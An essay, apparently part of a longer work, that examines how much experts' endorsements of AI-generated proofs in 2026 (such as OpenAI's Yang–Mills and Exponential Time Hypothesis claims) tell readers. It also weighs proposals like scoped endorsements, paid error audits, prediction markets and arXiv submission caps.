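Nobody has run that experiment, but in 2026 specialists attached their names to AI-generated results after doing very different amounts of checking. Some worked through the calculations themselves. Others compared a theorem in Lean with the claim it was supposed to prove, or commented before they had time to digest the proof. The results also differed in difficulty and importance, so we can't use these cases to isolate the effect of a name on readers. For each case, though, we can ask who signed, what they could have checked, and who would have suffered from a mistake.

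### A week of checking by hand

In January 2026 Andrew Strominger, a theoretical physicist at Harvard, took a problem to OpenAI. He had stalled while trying to prove a conjecture about gluons, which carry the force that holds atomic nuclei together. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026), the publicly available GPT-5.2 Pro proposed an answer, and a more powerful internal model proved it after running for 12 hours.

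Strominger, Alfredo Guevara, David Skinner and Alex Lupsasca then spent a week analyzing the solution, checking the calculations by hand and writing the paper. All four signed it, as did Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president. Lupsasca also works at OpenAI, so two of the five authors worked for a company that stood to gain from the announcement.

The other three had ordinary academic reputations at stake, and they were well qualified to make this check. Strominger had deliberately chosen a problem that physicists understood well enough to state clearly. He wasn't sure he could have solved it himself without unlimited time, but a formula can be much easier to verify than to find. The argument from reputational stake fits this kind of case best, because the authors would take the blame for an error and probably had a good chance of finding one.

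Weil's record suggests that an exposed mistake may do less damage to a company executive than to an academic. In October 2025 he posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician whose website lists these problems, called this "a dramatic misinterpretation", according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. "Open" on the site meant only that Bloom knew of no solution, and GPT-5 had found existing papers he had missed. Weil deleted the post. Four months later he was leading OpenAI's science initiative and signed a physics paper.

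The same episode made Bloom's later endorsement more informative. When he vouched for OpenAI's unit-distance proof in May 2026, readers already knew that he would contradict the company in public if he thought it was wrong. They could not have learned this from his fame or publications. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* also quotes him as saying that people still play "a vital role in discussing, digesting, and improving this proof".

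### Five physicists and a million lines of code

The five physicists who vouched for OpenAI's Yang–Mills result in November did much less of this digesting. Yang–Mills theory is a set of equations that physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Its predictions match experiments very closely, but mathematicians want proof that the quantum version is a consistent, precisely defined theory. The prize problem, as stated by Douglas (2004) in *Report on the Status of the Yang-Mills Millenium Prize Problem*, requires a proof that the theory exists in four-dimensional space-time, for each of a broad class of symmetries, and that it has a mass gap. A theory has a mass gap if its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero.

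OpenAI said its model produced a written proof of existence on 9 September 2026 and that it finished the Lean formalisation on 16 October. Ten days later it announced the result, with wider claims about physics, but did not publish the proof. It gave the material to a group of Shepherds led by David Gross, a Nobel laureate at the University of California, Santa Barbara. According to Троицкий вариант — Наука's *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (2026), OpenAI approached Gross, who recruited Michael Douglas and Arthur Jaffe of Harvard, Igor Klebanov of Princeton and Nikita Nekrasov of Stony Brook.

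Hindustan Times reported that the group wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it. On 10 November, after checking that the theorem in the Lean code matched the problem, the five said they were satisfied and published the code, which is about a million lines long. They withheld the 1,147-page written proof, which they said they "do not claim to fully understand", according to Mint.

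Fifteen days would be very little time to understand more than a thousand pages of new mathematics, but it is a more reasonable time to compare a Lean theorem and its definitions with the official problem. Some of the experts were unusually well prepared to do this. Jaffe had written the official description of the prize problem with Edward Witten of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Douglas had been following the problem for more than twenty years and knew Lean. His library *lgt* contains a machine-checked proof, completed in May 2026, of a mass gap in a simplified version of the theory, in which a grid of points replaces continuous space-time.

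The experts had the most reputation at stake in what they had checked themselves. If the Lean theorem did not match the problem, they would have been wrong about something they had examined, but if someone found a gap in the written proof, the experts could point out that they had never claimed to follow all of it. Saying so in advance gave the manuscript somewhat less protection, but it gave readers a more accurate idea of what the endorsement meant.

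It is harder to say how much they stood to lose. Gross and Jaffe are both in their eighties, so on Blais's model sanctions should have little effect on them unless they care how people will remember them. A joint statement also spreads any blame among five people, and it does not show whether each of them compared the code with the problem independently. If Klebanov and Nekrasov relied on Jaffe's knowledge of the problem and Douglas's knowledge of Lean, as would have been sensible, the statement may rest on only one or two checks.

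### What the group vouched for

OpenAI's announcement covered much more than the theorem the group checked. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that OpenAI also claimed to have proved the existence of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of quarks and gluons, and of "a unified completion of the Standard Model". The Standard Model is the theory of all known elementary particles and every fundamental force except gravity.

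| Claim | What the group had said by the end of November |
|---|---|
| Pure Yang–Mills theory exists | Satisfied, because the Lean theorem matched the problem |
| The 1,147-page written proof is correct | Did not claim to understand it fully |
| Quantum chromodynamics exists | No verdict on 10 November; an incomplete assessment later in the month |
| A unified completion of the Standard Model exists | No verdict on 10 November; an incomplete assessment later in the month |

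OpenAI did not claim to have proved the mass gap, so the group had nothing to endorse there.

News coverage could easily have given readers a different impression. Mint accurately explained what the group had checked, but its headline was that AI had proved a theory underpinning fundamental physics to be "trustworthy". Physicists had trusted the theory for decades because of experiments, and a proof that it exists was unlikely to change that. Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* overstated the physicists' doubts. Of the South African researchers in the article, only George Ellis doubted the claim itself. The others mostly explained why it would not help to unify quantum mechanics with gravity. One of them, Vishnu Jejjala, accepted that a computer could verify the answer line by line, but thought the proof offered certainty without the clarity that physicists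 want.

### Whether it was the right theorem

Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University and a long-standing critic of exaggerated claims in fundamental physics, disputed even the part that the group had endorsed. Within a day of the code's release, he argued that the theorem was weaker than OpenAI had advertised. Lean cannot settle this objection, because it concerns whether the formal statement matches the claim OpenAI advertised.

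One way to construct a quantum theory of this kind is to start with a finite grid of points in place of space-time, because the equations are well defined there. Mathematicians then make the grid finer and larger and try to show that the results approach a limit. A compactness argument shows that some selection from these approximations has a limit, but other selections may have different ones. For example, taking every second term of the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on gives all 0s or all 1s, depending on where one starts. Compactness alone also does not show that the limit has the desired physical properties, such as interacting particles.

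Woit quoted the official description by Jaffe and Witten, which excludes existence by compactness as a solution unless the solver uses other techniques to establish properties of the limit, such as the mass gap or the axioms of quantum field theory. He argued that OpenAI had proved existence only by compactness and had established nothing comparable to the mass gap. Head Topics likewise reported that the paper accompanying the code does not claim that the limit is unique or that a mass gap exists.

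The objection is serious because it rests on a published standard that predates the result. But one of the two people who wrote that standard belonged to the group that accepted the theorem, and the other, Witten, told Mint that the proof was a "very important milestone". Both presumably knew what they had meant to exclude. Still, a proof can be a milestone without satisfying the terms of the prize, and a group can overlook a condition that one of its members wrote. The dispute is over whether the properties established in the Lean code are enough. Specialists can settle that by reading the code and the official description, whatever they think of the people on either side.

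Witten's assessment also gives readers a different kind of evidence, about whether such a proof was within reach. He told Mint that it builds on Tadeusz Balaban's programme from the 1980s, which was very complicated but had "no obvious showstoppers", and he thought that ten Balabans could have finished it by the 1990s. If so, a machine that can do enormous amounts of careful work could plausibly have succeeded. That is a reason to assign the result a higher prior, but it isn't a check of this particular proof. Witten also expected the result to have little effect on how physicists work, and guessed that the mass gap was still "pretty far off".

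Woit's criticism of the wider physics claims was stronger, because nobody in the group had endorsed them when the announcement appeared. Once he could see the manuscript, he found that the supposed completion of the Standard Model was a theory based on a larger symmetry, SU(5). It had no Higgs field, which gives particles their masses in the Standard Model, and it did not explain how the larger symmetry would break down into the forces that physicists observe. He concluded that it had nothing to do with the Standard Model. A proof that some SU(5) theory exists could be valid without justifying OpenAI's description.

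He also noted that no physicist's name appeared on the manuscript, although at least one had probably helped to produce it and decide how to promote it. Whoever chose the phrase about the Standard Model faces no obvious personal loss if physicists reject it. Readers knew the names of the five people in Gross's group, but that group had vouched for something narrower. Woit called the whole manuscript slop after what seems to have been a fairly brief look. That verdict deserves less weight than his specific objections, which others can check against the text.

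### A month without the manuscript

The group kept the written proof private for about a month. According to The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics*, the group had decided to prepare its own account before releasing the material. In late November, after what it called a good deal of controversy, the group published the manuscript with its assessments of the supplementary material.

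The group defended the delay when it ended it. Its members said that OpenAI had brought them an important claim they had neither expected nor asked for, and that they had thought it their responsibility to check it carefully before distributing it. They compared this with the work of arXiv's moderators, who look at papers before posting them. One critic replied that arXiv does not announce a paper's title and conclusions while holding back the paper. The reply is fair because OpenAI had already publicised the result, so keeping the manuscript private could no longer protect anyone from a false claim. It did stop other experts from examining the reasons for the claim.

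Secrecy also reduced the exposure rate. The Lean code was open to criticism from 10 November, and Woit raised a substantial objection almost at once. But until the manuscript came out, nobody outside the group could find a flaw in the written proof or a mismatch between it and the code. The misleading description of the SU(5) theory was also hard to refute while the theory was secret, although Woit had guessed roughly what it was.

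The members had something to gain from going first. OpenAI said it would seek no academic credit for its models' discoveries, and that the experts would get credit for the explanations they wrote, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. Nobody has shown that this influenced the group's decision, and a wish to avoid spreading an error is enough to explain it. But exclusive access raises the benefit of taking part, and in the model set out earlier, a larger benefit makes people more willing to endorse a result they have not fully checked. The advantage was also short-lived, as Woit reported that within hours of the code's release, other people were using AI agents to derive and publish their own written versions.

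### AGMAI and borrowed reputation

A panel of mathematicians had advised AI companies against this arrangement the day before OpenAI announced it. OpenAI had helped set up the panel, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), in September, after its Navier–Stokes announcement led to an angry dispute about credit and 27 Fields medallists signed an open letter criticising AI companies. The panel has nine members, including Witten, W. T. Gowers and Martin Hairer. They take no money from OpenAI and are free to publish unsolicited advice, according to Infobae's *OpenAI se apoya en un grupo de matemáticos de élite* (2026).

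In a text dated 25 October, AGMAI recommended that companies not choose in advance which mathematicians will receive a result and present it to everyone else. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* lists the three dangers AGMAI identified: unequal access, borrowed reputation and biased selection. AGMAI proposed instead that companies put results in scientific repositories they do not control, add Lean formalisations and explain how they chose the problems. UA.News adds that AGMAI also wanted funding for the experts who analyse the results. After the announcement, AGMAI called for the immediate release of the Yang–Mills material.

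Borrowed reputation is a problem because it separates the benefit of an endorsement from the risk. In the model, the scientist who benefits from endorsing a result also bears the loss if it is wrong. When a company recruits outside experts, it receives much of the publicity while they provide most of the personal credibility. The company therefore has a reason to describe the result more broadly than the experts would, and it can do so without asking them to sign that description. For example, Gross's group had not endorsed the claim about the Standard Model, but the members' names appeared in the same news reports.

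Experts' names can also make a claim more credible before the experts have checked it. From 26 October to 10 November, readers knew that five eminent physicists had the proof, but not what they thought of it. This was slight evidence in its favour, since a company that expected the proof to fail would have been unwise to give it to Jaffe. But readers who assumed that the five believed the result credited OpenAI with an endorsement that nobody had yet made.

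An expert's approval is weaker evidence when a company can choose which verdicts to publicise. As before, approval from an expert who catches 60 per cent of errors raises the probability that a result is correct from 0.80 to 0.91. Suppose instead that a company privately asks three such experts, working independently, and publicises one of the approvals it receives. A wrong result will get at least one approval 78 per cent of the time, so a reader who knew about the procedure would raise her probability only to 0.84. OpenAI avoided this problem in October by naming its groups before they reported, which made an unfavourable verdict difficult to hide, but readers don't know whether other experts had declined to take part.

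Infobae quotes Hairer, who had also signed the medallists' letter, as warning that it would be very naive to think AI labs would not try to twist AGMAI's words for their own publicity. His remark may make it harder for OpenAI to use his name for credibility, because anyone who looks him up will find it.

Choosing experts in advance has some merit, because few people will spend months on an impenetrable manuscript without some assurance that the effort will be worthwhile, and early access provides one. But OpenAI released its third result that day, a proof about the behaviour of waves, immediately and without appointing any experts to present it. It told The Tribune that it did not yet know which approach would be most useful. Because the three results come from different fields, comparing what happens to them will reveal little about the approaches.

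### Experts who declined to certify

The computer scientists whom OpenAI recruited at the same time found a way to examine a result while lending it much less of their credibility. The result concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each of *n* variables satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition involves at most three variables. There are 2ⁿ possible choices, or about 10³⁰ when *n* is 100. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is the conjecture that some exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case, meaning that for some constant *δ* greater than zero, no algorithm can solve every such problem in 2^(*δn*) steps.

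OpenAI claimed that its model had found an algorithm that beats this limit, which would disprove the hypothesis. Hundreds of papers rely on ETH to show that other problems have no fast solution. OpenAI asked Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi of the University of California, San Diego, who helped propose the hypothesis in 1999, to examine the proof with Ryan Williams of MIT.

These three wrote an open letter saying that their participation should not be taken as certification. The letter also asked who should see AI results early, how to reward the people who check and explain them, and how to support students. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that the three asked OpenAI for all the raw data, and that the company agreed to publish it and to fund a conference. The written proof and the Lean formalisation were public from the first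 day. According to SMARTmania, Williams said that they had signed no confidentiality agreement and would not be paid.

Because the three had not yet endorsed the refutation, they had little to lose if it failed, and their involvement would not have made a reader who took their letter literally more confident in it. Other experts could look for errors from the start, which Gross's arrangement prevented for the written Yang–Mills proof. Yet OpenAI benefited from the association. SMARTmania, for instance, mentions in its headline that the scientists who devised the hypothesis are now checking its refutation. A reader who stops at the headline could easily think they approve of it.

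If Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams eventually endorse the proof, their endorsements should count for a lot. Impagliazzo and Paturi helped create the hypothesis, which presumably gives them a reason to look hard for a flaw. *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions*, in The News International, reports that Williams had doubted the hypothesis for years and felt vindicated, while Paturi was surprised and Impagliazzo was uneasy that a machine had found the proof. People who begin with opposite expectations are less likely to miss an error for the same reason. The News International also reports that Anthropic announced a refutation by its own models. Agreement between two companies' systems is further evidence, but only so far as the systems do not share sources or make the same mistakes.

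An endorsement would also need to specify which result it covered. OpenAI says that its model found the proof on 16 October and that Lean verified it the next day. But the Lean version proves a slightly weaker limit on the running time than the paper claims, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*. The weaker limit is still enough to refute ETH, but as with the Navier–Stokes lemmas, the Lean verification does not cover the paper's stronger claim.

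### Presuming that a proof is correct

Henry Yuen, a computer scientist at Columbia, responded to another of OpenAI's results before he had studied it. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he wrote, "I presume the proof is correct (there's supposedly a Lean formalization, after all)", and added that he would need some time to digest it.

The theorem concerns games in which two players answer a referee's questions without communicating, though they may share entangled quantum particles. If they cannot be sure of winning one round, their chance of winning all the rounds played at once should shrink as the number of rounds grows. Yuen proved in 2016 that it shrinks at least at a polynomial rate, for example in proportion to 1/*n* for *n* rounds. OpenAI's model generated a claimed proof that it shrinks exponentially, as 1/2ⁿ does. With 20 rounds, those examples give chances of one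 in 20 and about one in a million. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* lists the theorem among its ten results.

Few people were better qualified than Yuen to check this proof, since it started where his own paper had left off. But he had not yet checked it when he wrote the note, so his presumption that it was correct gave readers little evidence beyond the Lean formalisation. He had seen enough to recognise that the argument got past the limitations of his old strategy, which is some evidence that the approach was sensible.

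Yuen made all this plain, so he risked very little. If the proof failed, colleagues could hardly blame him, because he had said he was only presuming it was correct. His opinion becomes misleading when other people repeat it without his reason for it. A reader who hears that there is a Lean formalisation, and separately that a leading specialist believes the proof, may think she has two pieces of evidence, even though the specialist's belief rests on the formalisation. She could repeat this mistake with every other specialist who presumes the proof correct for the same reason.

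### Hundreds of manuscripts without an endorser

Readers had no specialist's name to rely on for most of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October. The manuscripts address 372 major problems, according to Engadget. The advisory group AGMAI had not endorsed them. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day, or 0.4 per cent of the release. That figure is a minimum for the share of faulty manuscripts and probably a poor estimate of it. OpenAI had warned that the results without a Lean formalisation could contain errors, according to The Next Web.

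The release also attracted praise that readers could mistake for endorsement. It included a result related to the Riemann hypothesis, another of the Millennium Prize problems. The hypothesis is that all the important zeros of a certain function closely connected with prime numbers, the values at which it equals zero, lie on a single line. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's result was about a zero-free region, an area where the function never equals zero. This narrows down where the zeros can be, but it does not prove that they all lie on the line.

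Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reported that Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers, wrote that if a person had done this it would mean "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked". He was judging how important the result would be, which an expert can do within minutes from the statement alone, and that judgement can still be right if the proof later fails. He posted the comment as mathematicians were beginning to absorb the release, and nothing in the comment suggests that he had checked the argument. A reader who took it as a sign that the proof was correct would have been relying on a check he never claimed to have made.

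## Arrangements meant to make a name informative again

Much of the confusion in these cases would disappear if every endorser stated exactly what she had checked. With such a scoped endorsement, her name would cover only that part of the work. Other proposals are meant to raise the detection rate or the exposure rate, give the endorser something more definite to lose, or limit how many results one person can put forward.

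### Stating what the endorser checked

In the earlier example where only half of all endorsers checked, a signature raised the probability that a result was correct to just 0.85. If endorsers truthfully said whether they had checked, a reader could put that probability at 0.91 when they had and 0.80 when they had not. She would be better informed even though nobody had become better at finding errors.

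People who have not checked a result have a reason to claim that they have, so an endorser's statement needs to be hard to fake. "I verified the proof" is almost impossible to disprove, since an honest checker could have missed the same error. "I compared every definition in the Lean code with the official problem" is riskier to say falsely, because an obvious mismatch would embarrass whoever said it. But an endorser can narrow her statement until she has almost nothing to lose. Careful wording also does not help readers who see only the names. The Yang–Mills group's wording, for instance, did not prevent a misleading headline.

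Some authors have tried to show where each part of a paper came from. *Extremal descendant integrals on moduli spaces of curves* (Johannes Schmitt, 2025) presents an inequality that Schmitt discovered and proved with AI systems. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro produced the proofs, and Claude wrote some of the text. Schmitt labelled every paragraph as human or AI-written and linked to his prompts and the transcripts. The main weakness is that the labels don't show how carefully he checked each paragraph, so an AI-written paragraph he had gone through line by line would get the same label as one he had skimmed.

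Binkyte, Abuaddba and colleagues (2026), in *Inspectable AI for Science*, propose a standard format for such records, covering the model's version and settings, the prompts, the outputs and the human edits. They demonstrated it on a literature review. A digital fingerprint of the input files lets others check that the files haven't changed. On the summary card for the demonstration, they also say they verified every claim and reference. Readers have to take that on trust, because a log of prompts doesn't show whether anyone read the sources.

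Few authors disclose even whether they used AI. *Rethinking Publication* (Lu, Karanjai and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 75,000 papers published since 2023, of which about 0.1 per cent explicitly disclosed AI use, although 70 per cent of journals had adopted mandatory disclosure policies. Some of the other papers presumably involved no AI, so the figure does not show how many authors broke the rules. But authors have little reason to disclose something that makes readers trust them less, and a candid endorser may likewise look weaker than a vague one.

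### The Leiden Declaration

Schmitt was also one of the 16 people who wrote the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, published on 2 June 2026. It grew out of a conference in Leiden in September 2025. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

The group wants mathematicians to include a section in their papers disclosing the automated tools they used, including language models and proof assistants. It also wants reviewers who use AI to disclose how, and to take responsibility for any significant recommendation they make. When published work involved automated techniques, responsibility for correct arguments and for complete, accurate citations remains "exclusively with the human authors".

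Like the rules for medical journals, this settles who is responsible for an error but doesn't help that person find it. Readers would learn from the disclosure section which software an author used, but not which lemmas she had checked. The recommendations to mathematical organisations deal more directly with checking. They suggest that policies might require people to describe the central arguments of AI-generated proofs, or call for formal verification where appropriate, cross-checks against computations, or outside review before submission. These measures are optional, and the Declaration has no penalty for ignoring them.

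Gowers, who helped verify the unit-distance proof, has not endorsed the Declaration. According to siliconreckoner's *Mathematics is not rational really*, he objects to a passage saying that credit and responsibility belong to humans and should not go to automated systems. The passage treats credit and responsibility together, but readers may need a person to answer for a proof even if she deserves no credit for discovering it.

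### Making errors easier to find

Lovén proposes that journals certify, for some accepted papers, that somebody has reproduced the computational claims. He also proposes publishing separate verdicts on different parts of a paper. Software could do most of the routine work, such as checking that numbers agree, citations are accurate and code runs as described, while people judge the results and whether the framing is sound.

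The main obstacle is labour. Some computing conferences already ask reviewers to rerun submitted code, and Lovén concludes from their experience that they lack willing people more than technology. He therefore wants universities to reward checking when they hire, and funders to pay for it so that checkers do not depend on the authors they assess. Authors would also have to disclose every certification they had sought, so that a company could not consult three experts and publicise only the approval. Reproduction also works best for computations. When an experiment depends on practical skill, scientists may disagree about whether a repetition failed because the claim was wrong or because the repetition was done badly.

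Authors could also set out their arguments so that they are easier to check. Ma proposes adding a "blueprint" to each paper, which breaks the research into claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions and records how these support or contradict one another. The author would do this once, sparing each reader from having to reconstruct the structure herself. In the model set out earlier, a scientist whose detection rate was below 25 per cent would not check, however large her stake. Halving the effort of checking would lower that threshold to 12.5 per cent. But readers would still learn little from the signature of someone who catches so few errors, so a blueprint would have to help her see errors as well as save her time. Ma has built a prototype, but a good blueprint takes expert judgement to make, and an AI system could presumably generate a plausible bad one.

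Lu, Karanjai and colleagues propose certifying a result separately from recognising its authors. Reviewers would first decide whether the work was sound, regardless of who or what produced it. They would then grade the contribution by whether the best available AI system could have made it. An A means that it could, a B means that the work needed human judgement at identifiable stages, and a C means that even formulating the problem took an insight beyond current systems. In one invented example, an AI system reports that it has made a circuit-design program faster, and a researcher earns a B for noticing that part of the gain comes from wrongly discarding valid designs.

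The scheme also distinguishes an "endorser", who has reviewed an AI system's output and accepts responsibility for its quality, from a full author, who has verified all of it. Readers would benefit from knowing which kind of signature a paper carried. They could infer little about correctness from the grades, though, and Lu, Karanjai and colleagues accept that even a grade C contribution can be wrong. The scheme leaves judgments of soundness to the same kind of review as now, which presumably catches errors at the same rate. The researchers have so far tried the scheme on only two sample cases.

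*greCAPTCHA* (2026) proposes assessing whether authors understand their papers, because the text alone is no longer good evidence that they wrote it. Editors could ask an outside endorser similar questions. This might expose someone who signed without reading the paper, but a specialist can understand an argument well and still miss a flaw in it.

### Paying people to find mistakes

The ERROR programme (Estimating the Reliability and Robustness of Research) pays reviewers to look for mistakes in published papers. It began at the University of Bern in February 2024. Malte Elson, who leads it, described the terms that May in *Pay researchers to spot errors in published papers*. Reviewers receive up to 1,000 Swiss francs for each paper, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs depending on how serious the errors are. Authors receive 250 francs for cooperating and another 250 if the reviewer finds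 only minor errors or none.

By then ERROR had sent almost 60 invitations, and 13 sets of authors had agreed to take part. One review was complete, and it had found minor errors. These early results are weak evidence of how common serious errors are, especially since authors who doubt their own work can refuse. ERROR may therefore raise the exposure rate most for authors who have the least to fear from exposure.

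ERROR is also small, with a plan to review about 100 papers in four years. In the model's example, the benefit of endorsing is 1 and the stake is 8, so the exposure rate must exceed 12.5 per cent before a scientist loses by signing a result she knows to be wrong. Randomly auditing about 90 of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts could achieve that if the reviewers missed nothing. But a research-level proof would take far longer to check than most of the papers ERROR covers.

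Paid reviewers will mostly find errors that a competent person can detect, so audits would give endorsers a reason to look for ordinary slips but do little about deep flaws.

### Betting on a claim

The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Could Gambling Save Science?* (1995) that scientists should bet on disputed claims and that the public should treat the odds as the current consensus. In his scheme, a bank takes a dollar and issues two coupons, one paying a dollar if the claim proves true and the other if it proves false. If the first coupon trades at 80 cents, the implied probability that the claim is true is about 80 per cent. Hanson wanted colleagues to expect at least a token bet from anyone who made a claim.

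A bet can reveal confidence more precisely than a signature. Someone who pays 95 cents for a coupon worth $1 if the claim is true, purely to make money, must think the claim is at least 95 per cent likely to be true. But buying the coupon does not make her better at finding errors. Someone who would miss every error might be confident enough to pay the same price as someone who would catch them all.

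Hanson's case is stronger when we consider that a market gives able people a reason to check a claim and makes the overconfident pay for their mistakes. If the first coupon costs 80 cents, someone who finds a fatal flaw can buy the second for 20 cents and make a profit of 80 cents when the market settles. A market could therefore raise the exposure rate, provided that somebody can find the flaw and a judge can recognise it. For a very long proof, there may be nobody who can do either.

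Markets have had some success with questions that an experiment can settle. Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015) let researchers bet on whether psychology findings would replicate. For the 41 completed replications, market predictions were correct 71 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for predictions from a survey of the participants. Only 16 of the findings replicated, so someone who predicted failure every time would have been right 61 per cent of the time. The traders could use clues such as a small sample or a surprising claim, whereas an AI-generated proof may offer fewer clues to people who cannot follow it.

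### Rationing submissions

A cap on how many results a scientist can put forward makes her choose among them. In the model's example, she will sign a result unchecked if she thinks its chance of being wrong is at most 25 per cent. If signing it uses up a place she could have given to another result worth half as much to her, that limit falls to 12.5 per cent. The cap therefore works somewhat like a handicap, because even an honest person gives up a place, and people who submit in bulk give up the most.

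arXiv has tried two restrictions of this kind. Since 21 January 2026, first-time submitters have needed approval from an established arXiv author in their field, as Jones (2026) reported. Previously, according to Gault, an academic email address was enough. Ralph Wijers, who chaired arXiv's editorial council, told Jones that the rule was mostly meant to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from submitting rubbish.

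arXiv calls this approval an endorsement, but it is not a public statement that the paper is correct. The established author must know the newcomer or see the paper, but need not read it in detail, and arXiv does not tell readers who gave the approval. She risks little beyond losing the right to approve others. The rule may keep out some poor papers, at the cost of obstructing capable outsiders who know nobody in the field, but it does not make the names on a paper any more informative.

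From 1 October 2026, arXiv also limited each submitter to two papers a calendar month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, describes this as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use advanced AI. September's submissions had generated almost 9,000 support tickets. According to The Insider, arXiv had limited authors to three active submissions at a time since 2024. Rejected papers count towards the new monthly limit, which gives authors some reason to check a paper before submitting it.

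The table combines Boboris's figures with one for 2025 from RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?* and one for October 2026 from Times Higher Education.

| Month | Submissions to arXiv |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2025 | 26,646 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |
| October 2026 (first month of the cap) | 42,152 |

October's total was a record, but October is a day longer than September. Submissions per day rose by only about 1 per cent, compared with average growth of about 3.5 per cent a month over the previous year. The cap may have slowed growth, but one month is too little to tell because submissions also vary with the academic calendar.

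The cap's main weakness is that it applies only to the person who uploads a paper. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns uploading. Ten co-authors could upload 20 papers a month with all ten names on each, so the cap does not limit how many papers a scientist can sign. Authors can also post elsewhere, such as on Hexagon, which RMF24 describes as a site that collects AI-generated "pre-preprints" still awaiting verification.

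### A track record instead of a name

Readers might learn more from a measured error rate for the AI system, or for the procedure that checked its work, than from anyone's name. Suppose experts check 300 randomly chosen results from one system and find no errors. If they would have noticed any error, a reader can be 95 per cent confident that the system's error rate is below about 1 per cent. If a mathematician has vouched for ten AI-generated proofs and all were correct, a reader can be equally confident only that her error rate is below about 26 per cent. Few people will ever endorse enough results to have a precise record, but an AI system can produce hundreds quickly.

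First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research-level mathematics, has begun to collect this kind of evidence. Harvard FAS reports that reviewers formally graded each system's answers. According to the Harvard mathematician Lauren Williams, a few were correct and used significantly different proofs from the human ones. Three of the problems were not solved by any of the four teams. Nature reports that a UCLA team that had built its own software around ChatGPT did better than OpenAI's team, which used ChatGPT without such additions. A track record therefore applies to a particular combination of model and software, and may be misleading if either changes.

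To compile such records, researchers need to know which system produced each result. Vidal and Monperrus point out that editors and databases currently cannot distinguish AI authors from human ones, and they propose identifiers that would help. But companies release new models so often that a careful audit may describe a system that few people still use. The problems that the system worked on earlier may also have been easier than the one at hand. A record of a checking procedure could stay useful for longer. For example, a team could formalise every proof in Lean, have two specialists independently compare each formal statement with the original claim, and keep using this procedure as the models changed.

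Someone would still have to answer for choosing the procedure. Its record gives an average error rate for a group of results, and a person has to decide whether a new result belongs in that group and whether the team followed the procedure properly. She may be able to judge this without understanding a thousand-page proof, so colleagues could fairly blame her for a mistake. This is a good reason to make someone accountable, but it does not make her name better evidence than the record. If the procedure has an error rate of 1 per cent, that figure should largely determine how much a reader trusts the result, and her name mainly helps to assure the reader that the figure applies.

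Testing could also give endorsers a measured track record. Lovén wants funders to rely only on certifiers who undergo regular accuracy audits. An expert could take a similar test, judging a mix of proofs that the testers already know to be sound or faulty. If she caught 18 of 30 faulty proofs, her detection rate for proofs of that kind would probably be between about 40 and 77 per cent. The sound proofs would show how often she raised false alarms. She would need to repeat the test as AI systems began to make different mistakes.
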